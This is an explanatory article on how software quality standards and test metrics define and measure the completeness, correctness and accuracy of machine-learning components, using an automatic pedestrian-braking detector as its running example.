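# Accuracy, completeness and correctness of machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems

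## Learned components and the systems that depend on them

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To tell dogs from bears, a developer collects many pictures of both, labels each one correctly, and runs a training procedure that adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs mostly match the labels. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write good rules, such as recognising objects in images. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the spread of machine learning into cars, health care, manufacturing and robots that work near people, where a wrong output can injure someone.

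Anyone who approves a product with a learned component needs to know whether it does everything it should and whether its results are right. Software standards call these properties functional completeness and functional correctness, and engineers have long judged both against a written specification. For machine-learning components, the usual evidence is accuracy, the share of test cases on which the output was right. The usefulness of an accuracy figure depends on the data used to measure it and on the system that will use the output.

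### The component, the model and the system

In a car with a forward-facing camera and automatic emergency braking, learned software might output yes or no for each image, depending on whether it detects a pedestrian in the car's path. A yes can trigger the brakes.

Ordinary code first crops and rescales the camera image. A neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, then turns the pixels into a score between 0 and 1. Ordinary code compares the score with a fixed threshold and outputs yes or no. A conventionally programmed brake controller combines this answer with the car's speed and applies the brakes if needed. The network's parameters stay fixed once the car is on sale, so the network does not keep learning on the road.

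The neural network is the model. The learned component is the model together with the cropping, rescaling and threshold. The system is the whole chain, from the camera through the component and the controller to the brakes. *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2026) defines a component in the same way, as a data pipeline that prepares the inputs, a trained model, and optional post-processing that puts the outputs into the form other parts need. Lowering the threshold therefore changes the component but not the model, and the changed component misses fewer pedestrians but raises more false alarms.

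Developers can test some qualities of a product on the component alone, but others show up only in the assembled system. Lewis and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, sorted 80 groups of quality attributes this way. They judged that developers could test 44 of them on the component, that 65 were system properties that place requirements on the component, and that 10 made sense only for the whole system. Most of the 44 also appear among the 65. Response time is in both groups because a car needs a certain distance to stop, which leaves the component only a fraction of a second to answer. The four people who did the sorting agreed only moderately at first and settled their differences by discussion, so the counts reflect their judgement.

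The same researchers asked 22 practitioners what they test, or should test, in a machine-learning model. Accuracy and closely related properties made up about 19 per cent of the answers, and no other property accounted for much more than 6 per cent. The sample was small and recruited by invitation, but the result fits Lewis and colleagues' wider complaint that the people who build models often never see the requirements of the system their model will go into.

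### Training, validation and test data

The pedestrian component is trained by supervised learning, which uses inputs already labelled with the right answer. Each example is an image *x* with a label *u*, here a yes or no from a human annotator. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aviation, rail and car industries, describes training as a search, based on a set of pairs (*x*, *u*), for parameters θ that bring the function *h*<sub>θ</sub> as close as possible to an unknown target function. The target function would give the right answer for every image. A loss function measures the disagreement between outputs and labels on the training examples, and the training algorithm adjusts θ to reduce it.

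Developers divide their examples into three sets. The EU's AI Act gives each a legal definition, which the European Commission's *Article 3* reproduces online:

- Training data serve to fit the learnable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network.
- Validation data serve to evaluate the trained system and to tune whatever training does not set, such as the size of the network. They also help to prevent overfitting, in which a model matches the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones.
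- Testing data serve for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before the product goes on sale.

Test data become less independent with repeated use. A developer who changes a component after seeing its test result and then retests it on the same images has begun to tune it to those images, so the next result will tend to be too high. The National Academies therefore want a separate team to draw up its own data requirements and collect its own data for the final checks.

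Safety engineers and machine-learning practitioners use the word "validation" differently, which can confuse newcomers. In safety engineering, verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the need. The National Academies describe these as checking whether the system "is built correctly" and whether the right system was built. Suppose the specification for the pedestrian component covers people who stand or walk, and the component passes verification because tests confirm that it finds them. If the car then fails to brake for someone in a wheelchair, the specification was wrong, and validation should have caught the error. A validation data set in machine learning is used for tuning and does not show whether the system meets the need.

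### Hazards, safety functions and operating conditions

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a car that does not brake for a pedestrian, or one that brakes hard with no pedestrian ahead while another car follows close behind. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes the general standard IEC 61508, defines safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk. Some risk always remains, and what counts as tolerable depends on the values of the society that bears it.

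A safety function is something a system must do to keep a risk at an accepted level. IEC (2004), in its basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a machine whose rotating blade sits under a hinged cover that someone has to lift to clean the blade. A hazard analysis determines that once the cover is 5 mm up, the motor must lose power and a brake must engage, stopping the blade within one second. A risk assessment determines how dependably this must happen, based on how bad the injury could be (a bruise or an amputation) and how often anyone lifts the cover.

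The safety integrity level expresses that required dependability on a scale from 1 to 4. Safety integrity is the probability that the system performs its safety function under the stated conditions and over a stated time. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) ties each level to a band of risk reduction. Level 1 covers reductions by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, each further level covers a band ten times higher, and level 4 ends at 100,000. If an unprotected machine would kill someone about once in 10 years, a safety function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 falls within level 1. It lowers the frequency to about one death in 800 years but does not make the accident less deadly when it happens.

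A level belongs to a safety function, and so to everything that carries the function out. For the blade that means the interlock switch, the circuit, the motor and the brake. For the car it means the chain from camera to brakes, of which the neural network is one link. (The car industry grades its functions on a related scale of its own.)

A vehicle function's operational design domain is the set of conditions that its designers built it for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, takes its definition from the engineering society SAE and lists environment, geography, time of day, and traffic or road features as typical conditions. For the pedestrian component, the domain might be paved town streets by day and by night, in dry weather or light rain, with fog and snow excluded.

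Guidance from the University of York on autonomous vehicles calls for evidence that the vehicle operates safely inside its stated domain, detects when the domain's conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by returning control to the driver or by another low-risk manoeuvre. Developers who cannot produce enough evidence may have to narrow the domain. The National Academies point out that the software that checks for fog or failing light may itself be a learned component, and its errors can leave the car running in conditions it was not designed for.

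### Specification by example

Conventional safety engineering fixes the requirements first, and IEC's guide calls for them to be fully determined before anyone designs the safety system. This works well for the blade guard because an inspector can test the requirement by lifting the cover 5 mm and timing how long the blade takes to stop. In another IEC example, a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, which an inspector can check with a gauge and a stopwatch.

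Many problems start with the requirements, even in systems whose tasks engineers can write down. IEC's overview cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems of this kind, mostly at chemical plants and on machinery. The sample is small, but the specification was the primary cause in 44 per cent of the incidents, compared with 15 per cent for design and implementation.

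The requirement "detect pedestrians" is hard to specify at all. Delseny and colleagues try to do so with a dictionary. It defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" fixes the omission but leads to "human", which is no easier to test for, and each further definition replaces one undefined word with another. They concede that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness, and that the wheelchair case may show a wrong specification more than an ambiguous one. The difficulty matters in machine learning because the concept in the requirement is far removed from the data that the component receives. A committee could agree that pedestrians include people on foot, in wheelchairs and on scooters, and children in prams, but nobody knows how to write a rule in terms of pixel values that separates images with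 such a person from images without one.

The training examples therefore have to supply the part of the specification that cannot be put into words. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset must be treated as part of the specification and meet the demands engineers make of any specification, including correctness, completeness and consistency. It must also represent the real environment, since a type of street or clothing that is missing from the images is also missing from the requirement. The National Academies go a little further and describe the training examples as *the* specification of a learned component.

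Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. For inputs that fall between the collected examples, safety depends on the assumption that outputs vary smoothly, so an image between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. The National Academies note that some learning algorithms have inherent difficulty doing this.

Examples can also specify behavior that nobody wanted. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. This can happen even when every label in the dataset is correct, and a test set that also shows the bears in snow would not reveal the problem.

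Formal methods can certify that a network resists certain narrowly defined changes to its input, but according to the National Academies they do not scale to large networks, so verification currently depends on testing. Tests will find errors, because perception software built by machine learning "will never be perfect", in the Academies' words, and the rest of the system has to allow for them. Designers therefore set an accuracy target for the component by weighing the cost of collecting more data against the cost of catching the remaining errors elsewhere.

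This changes what a failed test means. If the blade takes two seconds to stop, the guard is defective and someone must repair it. If the pedestrian component gets one image wrong, that error alone does not establish whether the component is defective. Engineers also need to know how often it errs, in which direction and under what conditions. They have experience with failure rates, but mainly for hardware that wears out at random. IEC classes software errors separately, as systematic failures that someone built in. A learned component fits neither category neatly. With its parameters fixed, it gives the same wrong answer for the same image every time, as with any software error, but its developers can describe its errors as a whole only by their rate.

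### Ranks of standards documents

Much of the work of turning this into agreed practice happens in standards committees, whose documents differ in authority. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a technical report gives information but sets no requirements. A technical specification covers work still under development that may later become a standard, and a publicly available specification meets an urgent need and lasts at most six years. A draft International Standard goes to all national member bodies for comments and a vote, and it passes if two thirds of the responsible committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. A final yes-or-no vote normally precedes publication as a full International Standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, from two of the European standards organisations, explain that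 national bodies must adopt a European Standard unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard, although companies are generally free not to use it. Most standards cost money, and the free previews show only part of the text, so a reader who relies on a preview can miss later requirements.

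## How software standards define completeness and correctness

ISO and IEC jointly publish a family of software quality standards called SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation). ISO/IEC 25010 defines the qualities a product can have, ISO/IEC 25023 provides formulas for measuring them, and ISO/IEC 25059 adapts the definitions to AI systems. The general definitions and formulas suit software whose functions engineers can list and check one by one, but they only partly fit a learned component.

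### Functional suitability in ISO/IEC 25010

In the first edition of 25010, ISO/IEC (2011) divided product quality into eight broad characteristics, such as reliability and security. The second edition, by ISO/IEC (2023), has nine, because it adds safety. Completeness and correctness belong to the characteristic called functional suitability, which concerns whether a product's functions meet the stated and implied needs of its users under specified conditions. An implied need is one that nobody writes down, such as not braking for a picture of a pedestrian on the side of a bus. Functional suitability has three parts:

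- Functional completeness concerns whether the functions cover all the specified tasks and the users' objectives.
- Functional correctness concerns whether the results are right.
- Functional appropriateness concerns whether the functions help people accomplish their tasks, for example by sparing them unnecessary steps.

Suppose a specification requires a car to brake automatically for both vehicles and pedestrians. If the developers built only vehicle braking, the product is incomplete. If they built both but the car brakes for shadows, it is incorrect. If both work but the driver has to go through three menus to switch them on before every trip, the product is complete and correct but not very appropriate.

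The 2011 edition defined correctness as the degree to which a product provides "the correct results with the needed degree of precision", a phrase that ISO/IEC (2016) repeats in 25023. The 2023 edition defines it as the capability "to provide accurate results when used by intended users" and moves precision to a note, as one attribute of correctness. "Accurate" has its everyday meaning here and does not refer to a percentage of test cases.

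The older wording is more convenient for a learned component because a degree can be high or low, whereas a capability sounds like something a product either has or lacks, although ISO/IEC still intend people to measure it. The reference to intended users also fits awkwardly, since a pedestrian detector sends its output to a brake controller, not to a person.

The new safety characteristic includes failing safely and warning of hazards, so a product can do well on correctness and badly on safety. For example, a car's detector might be right on nearly every image, but the car might have no safe fallback if the camera fails.

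### What the ratio measures count

ISO/IEC 25023 measures all three parts of functional suitability with the same formula, *X* = 1 − *A*/*B*, where a result closer to 1 is better. The measures differ only in what *A* and *B* count.

| Measure in the 2016 edition | *A* | *B* |
|---|---|---|
| Functional completeness | functions missing | functions specified |
| Functional correctness | functions that are incorrect | functions considered |
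| Functional appropriateness, for one objective | missing or incorrect functions among those the objective requires | functions the objective requires |

If the specification of a driver-assistance product lists 20 functions and the developers have built 19, completeness is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. If tests show that one of the 19 does not work acceptably, correctness is 1 − 1/19, or about 0.95. For appropriateness, evaluators repeat the calculation for each objective and average the results. Avoiding collisions might require four functions, one of them faulty, which gives 0.75. Parking might require five functions that all work, which gives 1. The product's appropriateness is then 0.875.

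These formulas count functions, and pedestrian detection is one function however many images it processes. If the detector is right on 97 per cent of images, the evaluator has to decide whether that is "a reasonable and acceptable outcome", in ISO/IEC's words, and then count the detector as one correct or incorrect function. The result does not include the 97 per cent figure, and the formulas provide no criterion for making the decision, which is the hard part.

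The ratios have other weaknesses that apply to any software. Every function has the same weight, so missing emergency braking lowers the score as much as missing seat-position memory. ISO/IEC acknowledge this and suggest weighting functions by size, although size is not the same as importance for safety. The definition of completeness includes the users' objectives, but the formula counts only specified functions, so a need left out of the specification does not lower the score. ISO/IEC warn that requirements may be missing or inconsistent, and they advise evaluators to repeat the measurements as the specification develops. They set no pass marks, because an acceptable value depends on the product, its integrity level and its users.

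A January 2026 draft of the next edition would bring the formulas closer to those used in machine learning by adding a measure called functional accuracy (ISO/IEC, 2026). In this measure, *B* is the number of test cases for one function and *A* is the number that fail to meet a specified threshold. For example, an object-recognition function that misclassifies 10 of 100 images scores 0.9. Machine-learning developers would call this accuracy. The draft keeps the older count of correct functions and lets evaluators include the accuracy result in it.

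Another new measure, functional precision, is the share of test cases in which the result falls within a required range, such as half a degree for a temperature. Machine-learning developers instead use "precision" to mean the share of a detector's alarms that are genuine.

According to a note in the draft, values above 0.9 generally indicate high accuracy, depending on context. For a component that can trigger a car's brakes, one wrong answer in ten could be far too many. ISO/IEC also caution that every value depends on how adequate the test cases are, including how well they cover exceptional conditions.

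### What ISO/IEC 25059 changes for AI

The quality model for AI systems by ISO/IEC (2023) builds on the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010. It keeps the 2011 definitions of completeness, appropriateness and correctness, so it has no special definition of completeness for learned components. It adds a note to the definition of correctness that AI systems, particularly those based on machine learning, "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances".

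ISO/IEC's reason is that a certain error rate is expected in the outputs of such systems. They conclude that people need to measure correctness and incorrectness carefully, and for classification they refer to a separate technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213. They do not state what error rate would be acceptable. They add that correctness may trade off against robustness or efficient use of time and computing resources. For example, a smaller network might run faster but make more mistakes.

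The note is slightly inconsistent with the definition above it. Under the definition, correctness is a matter of degree, so a detector that is right on 97 per cent of images provides a high degree of it. In the note, a system either provides correctness in a given circumstance or fails to. Both uses are reasonable, but a supplier who promises "functional correctness" should make clear which one they mean.

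ISO/IEC 25059 also adds a fourth part to functional suitability, called functional adaptability. This is the degree to which an AI system can accurately acquire information from data, or from the results of its own past actions, and use it in later predictions. A system can, for example, learn continuously or switch between fixed models as conditions change. A car that used one fixed pedestrian detector by day and another by night would therefore count as adaptive.

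More adaptability is not always better. ISO/IEC note that a system can reinforce uncertain choices it made earlier and so become more likely to produce bad outcomes. A system that learns continuously can also give different results for the same input at different times, so a test result describes the system only as it was when tested.

Robustness, which ISO/IEC place under reliability, describes how well an AI system maintains its functional correctness "under any circumstances", including unfamiliar, biased, invalid or deliberately hostile inputs, outside interference and environmental conditions. This definition makes robustness a comparison of correctness across conditions. A detector that is right on 80 per cent of images in both sunshine and rain is more robust than one that falls from 99 per cent in sunshine to 92 per cent in rain, although the second detector is correct more often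 in both. A robustness figure therefore means little without the correctness figures. Evaluators also have to choose which circumstances to test, because nobody can test them all.

Machine-learning developers often call the quality of a model's outputs its "performance". ISO/IEC prefer "functional correctness" and describe performance as the more general term. This avoids confusion with "performance efficiency", which in ISO/IEC 25010 means speed, capacity and use of resources. An engineer who asks for better performance might want fewer errors or faster answers, and these goals can conflict.

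Evaluators need guidance as well as definitions. Technical specification 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024) gives guidance on evaluating AI systems, with a clause for each of the four parts of functional suitability. ISO/IEC are working on a second edition that is to contain a set of quality measures for AI systems.

### The draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059

National standards bodies voted on a second edition of the AI quality model from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. ISO/IEC's status page lists the vote as closed and the edition as still under development. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a web summary for software architects, already calls the edition a final draft. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025) is the European version of the same draft, and its catalogue entry gives July 2027 as the publication date.

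The draft adds a quality model for AI services and makes environmental sustainability a part of performance efficiency. It also aligns the AI quality model with the 2023 edition of 25010, and so adds safety as a characteristic. The definitions of functional adaptability and robustness stay the same, including the phrase "under any circumstances".

The draft also leaves the definition of functional correctness and its note about AI systems unchanged. It cites the 2023 edition of 25010 as the source of the definition but uses the 2011 wording, which refers to correct results and the needed degree of precision. If ISO and IEC publish the draft in this form, two current standards in the same family will define functional correctness differently. The practical difference is small, but it would still help for a contract that uses the term to name the standard it comes from.

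### Qualities of a component and qualities of a system

Lewis and colleagues developed their own quality model because ISO/IEC 25059 mixes attributes of whole systems with attributes of machine-learning components, which is little help to a developer who has only the component. Their example is co-existence, a product's ability to share a computer with other products without harming them. The developer of a pedestrian detector cannot test this with the detector alone, because the result depends on what else runs in the car. Co-existence can still lead to requirements that the developer can test, such as a limit on memory or response time.

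The team began with 163 attributes, copied word for word from three ISO/IEC standards and two earlier studies, one by the travel company Booking.com and one by academic researchers. They wrote each attribute on a card and grouped the duplicates, which produced the 80 groups mentioned earlier. The team wrote 35 distinct definitions for the groups that developers could test on a component. They then dropped trustworthiness because it combines several other attributes, and reduced the remaining 34 definitions to 30 through further rounds of discussion.

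Two of their definitions are easier to test than the ISO/IEC versions. They define functional correctness as a component's capability to meet the correctness requirements that come from the system. For the pedestrian detector, the engineers who know how the brakes use its answers would set these requirements. Their definition of robustness is the capability to preserve the level of correctness under *specified* faults or conditions, whereas the ISO/IEC definition refers to "any circumstances".

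The model's 30 attributes do not include functional completeness. This makes some sense, since a component with a single task has few functions to count, and the system's engineers decide which functions the car needs. But it leaves a gap, because the model covers whether "pedestrian" includes people in wheelchairs only indirectly, under fairness or inclusivity.

About 19 per cent of the answers in the researchers' survey concerned accuracy and related measures such as recall (the share of real positives that a component finds). That is roughly 24 of the 128 answers given by 22 practitioners. Because the percentage is a share of answers rather than practitioners, it is compatible with nearly every practitioner naming one of these measures. If all 22 had done so exactly once, these measures would have made up 17 per cent of the answers.

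The survey cannot show how common any testing practice is across industry. The participants came from a few organisations, including a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial company. The question combined what people do with what they think they should do. One researcher grouped the answers, and a second reviewed the groups. More than half of the participants had no experience with quality attributes beyond reading about them.

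All 22 survey respondents agreed that considering such attributes during testing reveals more problems before a product goes into use. They were giving their opinion, having accepted an invitation to a survey on the subject, and nobody counted the problems found with and without the model.

### Four meanings of "correct"

Requiring a component to be correct assumes there is something to check it against. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) found that the standard, the car industry's main one for functional safety, assumes engineers can fully specify a component's behaviour and verify the component against that specification. A pedestrian detector has no such specification. People can still judge whether its answer for a single image is right. It is less clear what it means to call the detector itself correct when everyone expects it to get some images wrong, and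 people use the word in at least four ways.

Correctness can be a matter of degree, as in the 2011 definition. A detector that is right on 97 per cent of images is then more correct than one that is right on 95 per cent of the same images. Developers can use this definition to compare versions of a component without agreeing on a required level of correctness. Without such a level, however, they cannot use it to decide whether the component is fit to go into a car. The definition also treats all errors alike unless someone reports them separately, although missing a child in the road and braking for a shadow have different consequences.

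Agreement with the training examples, taken literally, is an inadequate definition of correctness, although it follows from the National Academies' view that the examples are the specification. A table that stored every training image with its label would agree perfectly but could not label any new image. Mistakes in the labels would also count as correct. If the annotators overlooked pedestrians in dark clothing, a detector that missed them would agree with the examples, and a detector that found them would count as wrong. Delseny and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring the dataset itself to be correct, complete and consistent, but judging whether it meets that requirement takes a standard outside the dataset.

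Engineers can also write a partial specification, a list of properties that the component's answers must have. For example, a detector that draws a box around each person should not report a person four metres tall, change its answer when the image becomes slightly brighter, or lose a pedestrian in plain view for a single frame. A violation of such a property reveals a problem even when nobody has labelled the images. But these properties are far from sufficient, because a detector that answered "no pedestrian" to every image would satisfy all three.

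The remaining option is to call a component correct if it meets a stated statistical requirement, such as a detector missing no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians within 40 metres in daylight and dry weather. This gives a yes-or-no verdict while still allowing for errors, and it fits the definition of functional correctness that Lewis and colleagues use. It is the most practical of the four meanings for deciding whether to accept a component, if someone can justify the number and the test data resemble the conditions in the requirement.

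A detector can meet a requirement on its average miss rate and still have a serious fault. In a test with 100,000 pedestrians, the requirement above allows 100 misses. If 50 of those pedestrians use wheelchairs, a detector could miss all 50, plus 40 other people, and still pass. A separate limit for wheelchair users would reveal this fault, but only if the people writing the requirement thought of those users.

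Aviation researchers have a framework that separates this kind of mistake from a failure to meet the requirement. NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration have studied three "overarching properties" as an alternative basis for approving aircraft systems, which NASA researcher Holloway (2019) explains in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*. Intent means that the behaviour the developers defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want. Correctness means that the implementation matches the defined behaviour under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect.

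Under these definitions, the detector that misses every wheelchair user is correct, because it meets the requirement as written. The fault is that the requirement does not express what was intended. Further testing against the same requirement will not reveal this, so it has to be found through validation.

Innocuity poses a different difficulty for learned components. In conventional software, engineers can trace each piece of code to a requirement and examine whatever is left over. They cannot separate the parameters of a neural network in this way. If a network for recognising bears has learned to respond to snow, that behaviour is not in the requirements, but a reviewer has no separate piece of code to find and remove. Developers have to look for the behaviour in the network's outputs, for instance by testing it on pictures of bears without snow and of snow without bears.

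## Measuring accuracy on a labelled test set

Developers measure how often a learned component is right by running it on inputs whose correct answers they already have and counting the matches. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 4213, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), gives a method for assessing classification, in which a component assigns each input to a class such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Much of the advice about data uses "should", which marks a recommendation in such documents, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement.

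### The five steps of an assessment

ISO/IEC divide an assessment into five steps:

1. Determine the classification task. The pedestrian component has a binary task because it chooses between two classes. Other components choose one of several classes, or may give one input several labels at once.
2. Specify the metrics that suit the task.
3. Conduct the evaluation, which includes writing a plan, setting up the hardware and software, and preparing the data.
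4. Collect the component's output for every sample and analyse it.
5. Generate the results from the chosen metrics.

It matters whether a developer chooses the metric before or after seeing the outputs, because the same outputs can score 83 per cent on one metric and 99 per cent on another. A developer who chooses afterwards can pick the metric that gives the higher score.

ISO/IEC's definition of a classifier covers more than the trained model, so the test has to run the whole component, not just the neural network.

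### The confusion matrix and its measures

Suppose 500 of the 10,000 images in the test set show a pedestrian in the car's path. The component finds 450 of these and misses 50. It raises a false alarm on 95 of the other 9,500 images and correctly raises none on the remaining 9,405. A confusion matrix arranges these four counts by true class and predicted class.

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
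|---|---|---|
| Component answers yes | 450 true positives (TP) | 95 false positives (FP) |
| Component answers no | 50 false negatives (FN) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) |

ISO/IEC put the true classes in the columns of the confusion matrix. Some software puts them in the rows, so it is worth checking the headings before reading a number. All the common measures for a binary task are calculated from the matrix's four counts.

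| Measure | What it gives | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all images classified correctly | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 98.55% |
| Recall | share of pedestrian images found | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| Precision | share of alarms that are genuine | TP / (TP + FP) | 82.6% |
| Specificity | share of empty images correctly rejected | TN / (TN + FP) | 99% |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and specificity | (recall + specificity) / 2 | 94.5% |
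| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 86.1% |

The accuracy of 98.55 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because a component that never reported a pedestrian would score 95 per cent. It would be right on all 9,500 empty images but useless in a car. ISO/IEC recommend calculating such a trivial baseline to help interpret a score. Here the baseline makes 500 errors and the real component makes 145, which is 71 per cent fewer.

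Accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of error a component makes. Another component might find only 400 pedestrians but raise 45 false alarms. It would also make 145 errors, so its accuracy would be the same 98.55 per cent, but it would miss twice as many people. Its recall would be lower, at 80 per cent, and its precision higher, at 89.9 per cent. Which component is safer depends on how much harm each kind of error causes, and the confusion matrix doesn't show that.

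Balanced accuracy and F1 both expose the component that never reports anyone. Its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent, the average of a recall of 0 and a specificity of 100 per cent, and its F1 is 0. F1 leaves out true negatives entirely, so adding thousands of easy images of empty road does not raise it. It also treats precision and recall as equally important. Developers who disagree can use a weighted version:

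F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Values of β above 1 give recall more weight. With β = 2 the pedestrian component scores 88.4 per cent, and with β = 0.5 it scores 84.0 per cent.

Precision depends heavily on how common pedestrians are in the test set. In the example they appear in 1 image in 20. If they appeared in 1 image in 1,000 on the road, a million images would include 1,000 with a pedestrian, and the component would find 900 of them. At the same 99 per cent specificity, it would raise 9,990 false alarms among the rest. Precision would fall from 82.6 to 8.3 per cent, even though recall and specificity had not changed. Accuracy would rise slightly, to 99.0 per cent.

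With more than two classes, overall accuracy can hide poor performance on one of them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Assessment of Machine Learning Classification Performance* (2023), a national edition with the same text as TS 4213, gives an example with 4,964 samples in three classes. Overall accuracy is 85.9 per cent, mainly because 4,305 samples belong to one class that the classifier handles well. The classifier correctly labels only 29 per cent of the 223 samples in the smallest class. The average recall of the three classes, weighted equally, is 69.7 per cent. ISO/IEC call this macro-averaging, and for two classes it gives the same result as balanced accuracy.

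### Moving the threshold

Each decision threshold produces its own confusion matrix. An annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition shows this for a different classifier at five thresholds. The recall and false positive rate (one minus specificity) in the table below come from that annex. The remaining columns apply these rates to a test set of 500 images with pedestrians and 9,500 without.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Pedestrians found | False alarms | Precision |
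|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 18% | 0% | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 68% | 2% | 340 | 190 | 64% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 3% | 375 | 285 | 57% |
| 0.3 | 96% | 14% | 480 | 1,330 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 59% | 500 | 5,605 | 8% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 lets the model detect 105 more pedestrians but also produces 1,045 more false alarms. Two figures for the same model are therefore comparable only if they were measured at the same threshold.

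A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. The best point is the top left corner, where a component finds everyone and raises no false alarms. Random guessing gives a diagonal line. The pedestrian component from the main example has 90 per cent recall at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. This is well above the annex's curve, which reaches only 68 per cent recall at a false positive rate of 2 per cent.

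The area under the ROC curve summarises the curve in one number, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and its best point is the top right corner. Guessing gives a roughly flat line at the share of positives, here 5 per cent. The curve is more informative than the ROC curve when positives are rare. At the threshold of 0.3, the ROC point looks respectable, with 96 per cent recall and a false positive rate of 14 per cent, but the precision-recall point shows that nearly three quarters of the alarms are false. ISO/IEC therefore recommend the area under the precision-recall curve for unbalanced data, and the area under the ROC curve when both error rates matter about equally.

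Both areas summarise performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use in a car, but the installed component uses only one. A detector with the larger area can still perform worse at that threshold, so it is a good idea to follow ISO/IEC's advice and report the counts of true and false positives at representative settings.

Developers should choose the threshold on validation data so that the test images stay independent. ISO/IEC prohibit using test data to adjust hyperparameters (settings that training does not determine).

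### Boxes and numbers

Many detectors draw a box around each object they find, and an evaluator must decide how closely that box has to match the labelled one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area of overlap between the two boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the detector's box and the labelled box around a pedestrian are both 40 pixels wide and 100 high, but the detector's box is 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 3,000 pixels and the total area is 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the evaluator requires an IoU of at least 0.5, the box counts as a correct detection, but if the evaluator requires 0.75, it counts as a false alarm and the pedestrian counts as missed.

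An image has countless places where a detector could have drawn a box and rightly did not, so evaluators cannot count true negatives or calculate accuracy and specificity, which depend on them. They use average precision instead, the area under the precision-recall curve for a class of object. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) follows a common protocol that also averages over several IoU requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95. An average precision of 50 per cent therefore does not mean that half of the detector's boxes are right.

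When the output is a number, such as the distance to a pedestrian, evaluators measure the size of the error. The mean absolute error averages the errors without regard to sign. The root mean square error squares them, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large errors more weight. If four distance estimates are each wrong by 1 metre, both measures equal 1 metre. If three estimates are perfect and the fourth is wrong by 4 metres, the mean absolute error is still 1 metre, but the root mean square error is 2 metres. For braking, the largest error may matter more than either measure.

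Measurement scientists use some of these words differently. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, splits accuracy into trueness and precision. Trueness is how close the average of many results is to an accepted reference value, and precision is how closely repeated results agree. If a pedestrian is 20 metres away, a sensor that reads 21.9, 22.0 and 22.1 metres has good precision but poor trueness. The reverse holds for a sensor that reads 17, 20 and 23 metres.

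The pedestrian component's precision of 82.6 per cent is unrelated to precision in this sense. A fixed network gives the same result every time it processes the same image, even if most of its alarms are false. Sensor engineers and machine-learning developers often work on the same car, so a requirement for "95 per cent precision" could mislead one group or the other unless it includes a formula.

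### Keeping the test independent

ISO/IEC require that test data share no samples with the training data, since a network may have memorised the answers to those samples. Exact copies are easy to find and remove, but near-copies are harder. Researchers use RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, to test software that sorts documents into 16 types. Larson and Leach (2026) audited the collection in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* and found that 35.2 per cent of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

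Video from a car creates the same problem if developers assign individual frames to training and test sets at random. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same scene. Assigning whole journeys to one set or the other avoids most of this overlap.

Information leakage is a broader problem, in which a component scores well on a test by using information that it will not have in operation. ISO/IEC give the example of a model that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers, tested with several recordings of each person. Features such as vowel pronunciation can help with the task, but they can also identify the individual. If the same person appears in both training and test data, the model can match the voice to the label it learned for that person, even if no recording appears twice. Keeping each person's recordings in one set prevents this. A pedestrian test could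 leak in a similar way if the same few volunteers, wearing the same coats, appeared in both sets.

Channel effects arise when data reflect the collection method as well as the subject. In ISO/IEC's example, all the cat pictures in a dataset are high resolution and all the dog pictures are low resolution, so a model can tell cats from dogs by resolution alone. A model that does this will score well on test pictures with the same flaw. ISO/IEC suggest balancing the channels across the classes, such as by including cats and dogs at both resolutions. They also list environmental conditions as a cause, which would cover the earlier example of bears in snow.

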